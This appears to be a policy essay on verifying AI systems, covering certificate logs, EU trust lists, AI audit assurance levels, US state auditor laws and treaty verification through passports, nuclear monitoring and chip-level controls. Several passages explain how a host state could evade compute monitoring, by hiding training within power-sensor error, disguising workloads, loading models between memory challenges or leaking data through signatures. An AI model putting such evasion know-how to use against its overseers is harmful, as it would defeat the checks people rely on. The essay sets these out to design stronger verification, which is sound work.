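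Even when many log operators are admitted, certificate authorities may use only a few of them. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) counts which logs supplied the timestamps in new certificates. Let's Encrypt appeared to be the only authority that spread its certificates evenly over the available logs. Most others relied on logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. DigiCert and Sectigo each used only their own logs and Google's. Valsorda's company runs a competing log, and an AI model built the dashboard with code that Valsorda had not read, but two of the authorities confirmed the pattern.

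Their reasons were mundane. Google's certificate authority was using software written for an old rule that required one Google log, and it could not yet submit to the newer tiled logs. Sectigo had a fixed list of logs that staff edited by hand, usually only when a log was failing. The concentration also weakens security. John Schanck, who works on Firefox's list of revoked certificates, reported that Mozilla's software was having trouble reading several of the older logs. Certificates that appeared only in those logs reached the list slowly, if at all.

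A regulator that approved ten logs for AI records could end up with most receipts coming from two of them. It would need to measure how much each log is used, and could require at least one receipt from an operator with no ties to the issuer.

### Government trust lists in the EU

In the EU, governments decide which providers count. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, companies that provide electronic signatures, seals (the equivalent for organisations) and timestamps can apply for "qualified" status. An accredited assessor audits each qualified company at least every two years. A national supervisor grants or withdraws the status, and each country publishes a trust list of its qualified companies. The European Commission publishes a signed list of these lists, so software in Spain can find and check an Estonian provider.

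Sokolov (2026), in *Cryptographic Provenance for AI Outputs*, argues that AI companies could use these services to meet many of the EU AI Act's record-keeping duties. The paper is a draft and promotes Sokolov's own system, but the approach is practical because the services, lists and checking software already exist. Sokolov concedes that the system does not defend against a provider that swaps models under the same identifier.

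A 2024 amendment to eIDAS added qualified electronic ledgers, which must be run by one or more qualified providers. The ledger must establish where each record came from, keep the records in a unique chronological order, and make any later change immediately detectable. A court must then presume that the records are in the correct order and have not been altered, unless someone proves otherwise. It does not have to presume that their contents are true. The definition does not require a blockchain, so a transparency log run by a qualified provider could qualify.

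These lists cover providers of signatures and ledgers, not AI evaluators. A hospital could use a qualified seal to confirm that a report came from the laboratory named on it, but not that the laboratory knows how to test for biological risks. For that, the EU would need another list and a supervisor able to judge evaluators.

The two systems have also come into conflict, because the same 2024 amendment requires browsers to recognise qualified website certificates. A browser maker can take precautions against a certificate only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity, and the national supervisor can ask the browser maker to lift those precautions after investigating. Many security researchers objected that this would protect bad certificate authorities from quick removal. Google might not have been able to remove Entrust under a rule like this one, because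 it acted on a long record of poor compliance, not a known breach. But Entrust would have had a public body to hear its case.

### Who could refuse an unlogged model?

A browser checks every website automatically before the visitor sees it, and nearly everyone uses one of a handful of browsers. No organisation in AI has quite that position, but several could refuse models that lack a receipt from an accepted log.

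Cloud providers come closest technically, because they could hash a model's weights before starting it and look for the matching audit. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell models of their own or have invested in developers, so each would be judging its rivals. A developer with its own data centres could also avoid the check.

Public buyers can act without a new law by refusing to sign contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by AVERI, recommends building audits into public purchasing, with the strictest rules for health and defence. But buyers would have little to check. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes such a purchasing rule, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the rule, like the audits behind it, relies on methods that "do not yet exist". A buyer also checks the model when it signs the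 contract, but the developer may change the model the next week.

An insurer that relied on a bad report could lose money, which gives it a reason to read reports carefully. It could refuse to cover a hospital that used an unlogged model. It could also exclude AI from its policies, which is easier than judging audits. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' pending requests for such exclusions. Insurance would do little about the worst cases, because a catastrophe could cost more than any policy would pay.

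App stores already review and remove software, and Apple and Google could make a receipt a condition of listing. But most AI apps send prompts to a model on a remote server, so Apple and Google cannot see which model answers. Businesses that connect to a model directly do not use an app store. Apple and Google also have their own AI products to protect.

Regulators have the clearest authority, and affected companies can challenge them in court. From January 2027, Illinois will bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which over a year is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company the rule covers. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would create a stronger power. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*,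 it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. MLex (2026) reported in September that the bill had not advanced.

In the most promising arrangement, a regulator would decide which auditors and logs count, and buyers' software would check each model against the regulator's list, as browsers do with certificates. Cloud providers could run the same check without having to judge their rivals.

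### Four levels of assurance

A list of approved auditors also has to record how thorough each audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their forecasts of readiness date from January 2026.

| Level | Length and access | Estimated cost | What it could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly prompting the model through an API | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Now |
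| AAL-2 | Months, with some access to the model's internals, company documents and staff | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | By mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the auditors' monitoring systems, or collusion between several parties | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with surprise inspections and hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw | Perhaps late 2027 |

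They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The forecasts for the two upper levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. AAL-3 would require logs with cryptographic proof of origin, and AAL-4 would require tamper-evident logging throughout a company's systems, so both depend on the kind of infrastructure that auditors would also use to publish their results.

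They also want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, for example when a developer gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter. Each audit record would therefore need to include its level and conditions, and the hospital's software would have to check for later withdrawals as well as corrections.

To keep auditors independent, they propose that lead auditors own no shares in the developer, that other team members disclose theirs, and that people wait before moving between developers and audit firms. An audit firm should not depend heavily on one client. In other industries, one client can typically provide at most 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but they suspect that frontier AI has too few companies for that limit. If a firm earned all its income from frontier developers in equal shares, it would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%. If each of Zhu's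 twelve developers hired one auditor, only one such firm could exist. Audit firms will need other income, or the limit will have to be higher.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain from mandatory audits, which is a reason for caution about its recommendations. However, the limits on auditors' income and shareholdings would also apply to those organisations.

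### What Illinois and California require of auditors

Under Illinois's audit duty, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. The report must disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

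The Act sets no assurance level, no limit on an auditor's income from one client and no waiting period between jobs. It does not create a list of approved auditors, so a hospital would have to judge each one itself. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay for an AAL-3 audit. Illinois expects the developer to pay, so its audits could not reach that level. The audit also measures compliance with the Act, which includes following the developer's own framework, so a developer that followed a weak framework could pass.

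Developers may stop auditors from copying or keeping documents. This protects trade secrets but makes it hard to settle later disputes about what the auditor saw. Registering a salted hash of each document would help, provided the developer had to keep the originals and salts.

Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

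California has started with auditors, enacting two laws in September 2026. The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", along with procedures for suspending or removing them. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to hire such an organisation. The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct.

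California will therefore have a list of auditors but won't require developers to use them, while Illinois will require audits without listing who can do them. A federal law could combine the two. A draft bill from June 2026 would have required large developers to hire verifiers licensed by CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The later FRONTIER Act would also override state laws that impose new auditing duties on frontier developers, so it could replace Illinois's rule.

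### Who pays, and who is liable for a false report?

Paying auditors is a harder problem than paying for logs. At Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate, one AAL-2 audit would cost as much as running a log like Tuscolo for 96 years. An auditor who expects to be hired again also has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee for this year's audit is fixed. A regulator could collect the money from developers and pay the auditors itself. Illinois already divides the cost of administering its Act among large developers, and could add audit fees to what it charges them. The fees for twelve developers at AAL-2 would total at least $12 million a year.

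The Illinois Act sets no fine for an auditor who signs a false report, though the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also gives injured people no new right to sue, so they would have to rely on existing law, such as fraud or negligence. In California, a court may treat an audit performed to a recognised standard as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but not as conclusive.

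eIDAS is much tougher on those who sign. If a qualified provider breaches its duties and someone suffers a loss, the law presumes that the provider acted negligently or intentionally, and the provider has to prove otherwise. Applying that rule to AI auditors would make careless signatures expensive. It might also drive away the few qualified firms, since a single missed danger could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, on condition that they follow established good practice. An auditor who invented results would get no protection.

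The Transparency Coalition points to reputation as another safeguard, citing Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But investors had already lost their money by then, and Congress then created a public body, the PCAOB, to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

Removal can ruin an auditor, so auditors need a way to appeal. SB 813 lists grounds for removal but leaves the procedure to the agency. A fair procedure would let the agency suspend an auditor at once if its reports were likely to be false, then hold a hearing soon afterwards before people who did not make the first decision. The log should record the suspension, the reasons and the outcome, so that hospitals could immediately stop relying on the auditor's new reports and investigators could later see how the agency had behaved.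 Developers also need a way to challenge auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose letting developers correct factual errors in a draft and take unresolved disputes to arbitration, with their objections kept in the audit record.

The audited companies may also gain influence over the rules. MLex reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois and California laws, though their support doesn't show that the laws are weak. SB 813 requires the working groups on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the systems best, but their employers benefit from easy tests.

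Competition between auditors could make this worse, because developers have a reason to avoid a verifier that finds too much. Policy Gradients, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that licensed verifiers would compete to build good track records, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. A public log of appointments and findings would show when a developer changes auditors soon after a critical report, which is a warning sign. A regulator could go further and assign auditors at random from its list. But while so few firms qualify, the same ones would be chosen repeatedly, and the regulator might hesitate to remove any of them.

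## Can rival governments rely on the same records?

A regulator can assign auditors and punish false reports only in its own country. If the US and China agreed to limit the training of dangerous models, each would need evidence from data centres on the other's territory, where its inspectors would have no authority unless the agreement gave them some. Governments already rely on one another's signed records for passports and vaccinations, where both sides usually want the records to be accurate, and for nuclear weapons, where each suspects the other of cheating.

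### How a border post checks a foreign passport

The chip in an electronic passport holds the same details as the printed page, with a digital signature over them. The signature depends on two layers of keys:

1. Each state has a root key, which it keeps to itself and uses to certify its signing keys.
2. A signing key signs the data on each new passport's chip.
3. The border post reads the chip, checks the signature, and follows it back to the issuing state's root certificate.

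ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool* calls this passive authentication and treats it as the minimum check. Passive authentication doesn't detect data copied exactly onto another chip, so many passports also support a second check that a copied chip would fail.

The border post needs the public keys of every country whose citizens might arrive. If 160 states each sent their keys directly to the other 159, that would take 25,440 deliveries, with more needed whenever a key changed. Since 2007, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, has run a Public Key Directory so that each state can send its keys once, to a single place. The directory holds no personal data, according to ATCNews' *New ICAO border system will enhance security and process travellers faster* (2026).

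No world passport authority sits above the states. *ICAO Doc 9303 & Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC)* (Hornek, 2026) describes the arrangement as a sovereign framework with "no single root". The lack of a single root also limits the damage from a stolen key. A thief with Estonia's root key could forge Estonian passports but not Finnish ones. By contrast, DigiNotar, the Dutch certificate authority, could sign certificates for any website in the world.

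ICAO still has to make sure that a key comes from the state named on it. According to ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026), states completed 24 ceremonies in 2025 to deposit root certificates, and in 13 of them a representative brought the certificate to Montreal. ICAO publishes the results as a Master List, which had 536 certificates from 95 issuers at the end of 2025.

Governments that are hostile to one another take part in ICAO's scheme for verifying passports. According to ICAO's list of participants, the US joined in 2007, China in 2008, Ukraine in 2009, Russia in 2012 and Iran in 2014, and all five were still members at the end of 2025. Membership costs each participant $18,421.85 in 2026. It also commits them to very little, because each state vouches only for its own passports, and a border officer who has confirmed that a passport is genuine can still turn the traveller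 away. A treaty on AI would require much more, since each side would have to act on the other's records even when it suspected they were false.

### Joining the directory without using it

The directory had 107 participants at the end of 2025. Six of them are not ICAO member states (the UN, the EU, a southern African regional body, Hong Kong, Macao and Bermuda), so 101 of ICAO's 193 member states had joined. Over 160 states issue electronic passports, so dozens issue passports that other countries cannot easily check. ICAO wrote to the states that had not joined in July 2024 and received seven replies (ICAO, 2025). Their reasons for not joining included not knowing about the directory, not having decided which authority should join, and cost.

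Governments that join do not necessarily check passports' signatures. The US joined in November 2007, but just over two years later its border officers still could not fully verify the signatures on passports, including American ones. *Border Security* (2010), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended that the Department of Homeland Security build a system to do this, and the department agreed. In January 2014, the department's border agency told the auditors that it would not build the system because it had more urgent priorities and already ran other checks on foreign travellers, including biometric ones. *Wyden, McCaskill Urge Customs and Border Protection to Turn On Anti-Forgery Features* (2018), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, said that the agency still lacked the software. By then, the US had required visa-free visitors to carry passports with anti-forgery features in their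 chips for over a decade.

The records can also be incomplete or faulty. Nigeria joined the ICAO Public Key Directory (PKD) in 2009 but finished loading its root certificates only in July 2026, and some of its citizens had previously struggled to get their passports authenticated, according to Biometric Update's *Nigeria achieves full ICAO PKD integration for its biometric passport*. ICAO warns that some states' passport chips don't comply with its specifications and may create a "false sense of security".

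Even a routine change of format takes years when every state has to make it. Passport issuers have until January 2030 to adopt a new way of storing the photograph. The photograph was encoded correctly in only 25% of the sample passports at a test in Sydney in October 2024, and in 82% four months later in Singapore. These figures come from ICAO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Traveller Identification Programme (TAG/TRIP) Fifth Meeting Report* (2025). The chair of one working group told the same meeting that ICAO could judge the directory by how many compliant certificates it holds and whether border posts use them. An AI agreement would need a similar measure, since governments could sign up to a log of evaluations without ever checking its entries.

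### Two billion COVID certificates

The EU built a similar system in 2021 for proof of COVID vaccination, tests and recovery. A national health authority put the holder's details in a QR code and signed it. Each country sent its public keys, but no health data, to a central gateway. Other countries' checking apps downloaded the keys in advance, so an airline could scan a Spanish certificate in Poland without asking Spain about the passenger.

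By the end of October 2022, EU countries had issued more than two billion certificates, and 49 other countries and territories had joined the 27 member states in the system, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022). Open specifications made it easier for outsiders to build compatible systems.

The certificate succeeded partly because people without one could face tests or quarantine. The EU launched four digital tools to help people travel during the pandemic, and The Brussels Times' *EU auditors* reports that the certificate was the only one every member state used. Only four states adopted the EU's digital passenger form, and Italy issued over 90% of the forms. Member states stopped checking certificates once they lifted the restrictions. Seventeen required the certificate for travel in March 2022, seven in May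 and none in August.

The best-known abuse came in October 2021, when valid certificates in the names of Adolf Hitler and Mickey Mouse appeared online. The authorities concluded that somebody had got into a legitimate issuing system and used it to sign false details, without stealing a signing key, much as Horshack got Nikon's camera to sign a fake photograph. Withdrawing the key would have invalidated the fakes, but also every genuine certificate signed with it. Some countries could revoke individual certificates on their own territory, but the EU had no way to make those certificates show as invalid in other member states until 2022. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU Digital COVID Certificate* calls the number of fraudulent or mistaken certificates "very low" but gives no figure.

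The EU law behind the certificates expired on 30 June 2023. The next day, the World Health Organization took over the design as the basis of a global network for health certificates. Like the EU gateway, the network handles keys and leaves health data with the countries. The handover was possible because the system never depended on a central store of patients' records, which many governments would have refused to give to an international body.

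### Seismic data from a rival's territory

Governments can accept a passport on the issuing state's word alone, but checking compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires evidence that a state has not secretly exploded a nuclear bomb. Some of that evidence comes from instruments on the territory of the state being checked.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on this problem during the Cold War, when American officials wanted to put seismic sensors in the Soviet Union. If the sensors sent plain data, the Soviets could replace the tremor from a nuclear test with a quiet recording. If they sent encrypted data, the Soviets would suspect that the sensors were also spying. The solution was to leave the data readable and attach a digital signature made inside a sealed unit. The Soviets could read everything that left the country but could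 not change it unnoticed, and because anyone can check a signature with the public key, the Americans could not invent Soviet data either.

The treaty's monitoring network works on this principle. The treaty provides for 337 stations and laboratories in 89 countries, including the US, Russia and China, and about nine in ten are in operation. The stations detect tremors, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The host country's staff usually run the station. Its equipment signs and dates the data, and detectors warn if anyone opens the enclosure. The treaty organisation's data centre in Vienna checks the signatures and makes the data available to every state that has signed the treaty, so a government that distrusts the centre's conclusions can analyse the data itself.

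A signature cannot force a host country to send data. In August 2019, days after an explosion at a Russian missile test site, two Russian stations that detect radioactive particles stopped transmitting, and two more soon followed. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary, which was correct because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. Everyone could see that data was missing, but not what the stations would have measured.

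The main protection against tampering in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network is that seismic waves cross borders. North Korea has not signed the treaty and hosts no stations, yet the network detected all six of its nuclear tests from abroad. A country that tampered with its own seismometer would have to explain why its neighbours had recorded something different. An AI training run produces no comparable signal that other countries could record. Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power supply, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or running an existing one for customers.

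### Seals, cameras and shared instruments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a problem closer to that of AI, because it has to check what happens inside buildings. It starts with the operator's accounts. For each site and period, the material unaccounted for is:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plutonium store starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 120, ships 100 and has 517 left, so three kilograms are missing. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. In a plant that processes 800 kilograms, a 1% measurement error equals that amount, so accounts alone cannot rule out a theft at a large plant.

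Inspectors therefore visit, measure samples and compare the results with the books. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras sign their pictures so that the operator cannot substitute old ones. An intact seal saves inspectors from measuring the same material again. If the seal is broken, or the cameras miss a few weeks, they have to go back and recount.

The IAEA shares some instruments with the operator or with a regional inspectorate such as the EU's. Sharing saves money and space, but an operator who controls the only cable could feed the IAEA false readings. The IAEA therefore needs its own authenticated copy of the signal, taken as close to the sensor as possible and before it enters the operator's equipment. Each side can then draw its own conclusions from the same measurement.

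Monitoring still depends on the host country's consent. In February 2021, Iran stopped handing over recordings from some of the IAEA's cameras, although the cameras kept running. In June 2022, it removed 27 cameras. The IAEA could prove that there was a gap in its knowledge but could not fill it.

### What SLAFKA tested

In 2020, Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, worked with the Stimson Center, a US research institute, and the University of New South Wales on SLAFKA, a prototype that put nuclear accounting records on a permissioned ledger. Plant operators could report their stocks and transfers, and regulators and inspectors could see the entries they were entitled to see. Finland was interested because it is preparing to bury spent fuel deep underground, where nobody will be able to count it again, so the records will have to remain trustworthy for a very long time.

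SLAFKA showed that a permissioned ledger can handle this kind of bookkeeping with different access rights for different users. It is weak evidence that a ledger would help rivals, because Finland's operators, regulator and international inspectors already cooperate, nobody had a reason to attack the prototype, and it did not replace the system they use. A ledger would also not find the three missing kilograms in the example above, because an operator who lied about the closing stock would have entered a false number. The IAEA's most difficult disputes have been about undeclared material and lost access, not changes to old entries.

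### Layers of verification for AI

Researchers who study AI agreements assume that any single verification method will fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, sets out six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. A government trying to cheat would have to get past all six. Baker and colleagues caution that some of the technology does not exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues at Oxford, proposes similar combinations for states that have little trust in one another.

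The layers are needed because the state being checked may own the building, employ the staff and have years to take the equipment apart. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research group FAR.AI's summary of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that hardware attestation inside a data centre controlled by such an adversary is probably not enough. Current enclaves also work poorly with the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

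The host state can commit to a log of its models' inputs and outputs, and a trusted set of machines can then rerun a random sample. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that works around the small calculation differences that make this difficult, and RAND's Anjay Friedman discussed how to make the log complete. Between rivals, completeness is the harder problem. Rerunning the work can show that a logged answer came from the declared model, but a state could run a forbidden job on the same chips and leave it out of the log. To detect this, someone would have to record everything that entered and left the chips, using a device the host could not bypass.

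The two sides also have to agree on where to repeat the work. The host will not send its weights abroad, so the machines would probably have to be on its territory, under joint guard, with no outside connections.

**Measuring power.** Sensors on the electricity supply can roughly show what the chips are doing, because training and answering questions draw power in different patterns. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes the sensors' coarseness as a possible advantage, since less detailed measurements can reveal fewer secrets. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp presented early work on using power measurements to tell types of workload apart.

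The same coarseness leaves room to cheat. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that draw 700 watts each, and the sensors are accurate to 2%:

10,000 × 700 W × 2% = 140 kW, the power of 200 chips

200 chips × 8,760 hours = 1.75 million chip-hours a year

Meta reported using 1.46 million chip-hours to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. In a data centre with a million chips, the same 2% error would hide 175 million chip-hours a year, more than five times what Meta reported for its largest model of that generation. As with plutonium, a given percentage error matters more as the site grows. A state could also disguise training as ordinary service, for example by running useless calculations.

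**Filling the memory.** Most of these ideas require new equipment in every data centre. Baker outlined one that might work with existing chips. The verifier checks what is in a chip's memory by sending it challenges, or has the host prove that it has erased the memory. For example, a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory might run a permitted model of 16 gigabytes. The verifier fills the other 64 with random data and keeps asking for randomly chosen pieces, which the chip must return almost instantly. (A real model would also need some working space.) To hold a second model of 16 gigabytes, the chip would have to drop a quarter of the random data. The chance of getting caught within 17 questions would be:

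1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 99%

The time limit has to be short enough that the chip can't fetch the missing data from elsewhere. The host could also comply during the test and load the forbidden model afterwards, so the challenges would have to continue for as long as the agreement lasted.

**Proofs without trusted chips.** Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for much of this equipment. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that their cost has fallen over the past two years and real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. Two groups are working on proofs of how much computing a training run used. But a proof covers only the run the host chooses to prove.

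### Chips that need several signatures

A more ambitious proposal is to have the chips enforce the agreement. James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues described such a design, called "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in 2025. An extra processor next to each AI chip would monitor the chip and block work that breaks the rules, such as a training run above an agreed size. A tamper-resistant case would protect both. The design would be open to inspection, and new rules could take effect only with signatures from several parties.

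Who controls the rules depends on how many signatures a change needs. Suppose the US and its allies hold four of nine keys, China and its partners hold four, and a neutral country holds one. If a change needs five signatures, either side could rewrite the rules for everyone by winning over the neutral country. If it needs six, neither side can change the rules without the other, so either can block a change by refusing to sign. ICANN's seven officers normally all want the ceremony to succeed, but these keyholders might refuse to sign an urgent security repair in order to win a concession on something else.

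What happens when the parties disagree therefore matters as much as the threshold. If the chips follow the old rules until both sides approve new ones, a dispute changes nothing. If the chips stop working unless the parties renew a licence every month, either side can shut down the other's data centres by withholding its signatures. Monthly licences are better for punishing cheating, but few governments would run hospitals or armed forces on chips that depend on them.

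Even a perfect rule would apply only to chips that contain the extra processor. Millions of chips already in use lack it, and a state could keep those for secret work.

### Whose hardware?

| Method | What the host state could still hide | Hardware that the other side must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Physical tampering with the chips | The chip maker's |
| Repeating logged work | Jobs missing from the log | The recording device and the machines that repeat the work |
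| Power sensors | Small jobs, or training disguised as something else | The sensors and their cables |
| Memory challenges | Work done between challenges | The device that sends and times the challenges |
| Multi-signature chips | Work on older chips, or work the rules don't cover | The extra processor and its case |

None of these methods would find a data centre that the host had never declared. To find one, a rival would have to depend on satellite pictures, spies, whistleblowers, and data on electricity use and chip sales.

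Each government would find it hard to trust chips made by the other country's companies. Many of the world's most advanced AI chips come from NVIDIA, an American company, so China would have to believe that the US had not put a backdoor in them. The US would have the same worry about Huawei's chips in Chinese data centres. The workshop discussed open-source sensors and chips that both sides could examine, and mathematical proofs that a design has no flaws. These methods help check the design, but they do not show that the factory followed it.

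One answer from arms control is to choose devices at random. For example, the host supplies 100 sensors, and the visitors randomly pick 30 to take apart and destroy before the rest go into service. If the host had rigged five, the visitors would have about an 84% chance of finding at least one. Each side could also build its own sensor and install both on the same cable, as the IAEA does with shared instruments, and investigate whenever the readings differed.

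Simmons also identified a reason for the host to distrust the signing device. Making a signature usually involves a random number, and a dishonest device can choose that number to hide a message in the signature. A modern 64-byte signature could carry about 32 hidden bytes. At one signature a second, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about a thousand years, so the host need not worry about losing its model this way. But a single signature could leak a 32-byte encryption key, so the host would want to make sure that the device had no access to its keys.

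### What have the US and China agreed?

The US and Chinese governments have agreed on some principles but not on how to check compliance with them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

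The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

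None of these announcements sets up a shared record, inspections or a common list of trusted keys. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would also be very hard to verify, because the evidence would be inside weapons systems that neither side will open to the other.

The incident channel is the most likely place to start. If each government signed and numbered its notices, and both kept copies, neither could later deny having sent a warning or claim to have sent one that it hadn't. As with passports, each side would vouch only for its own statements, and the other could decide how much to trust them. This would require no new chips or access to data centres, but it would reveal only the incidents that a government chose to report.
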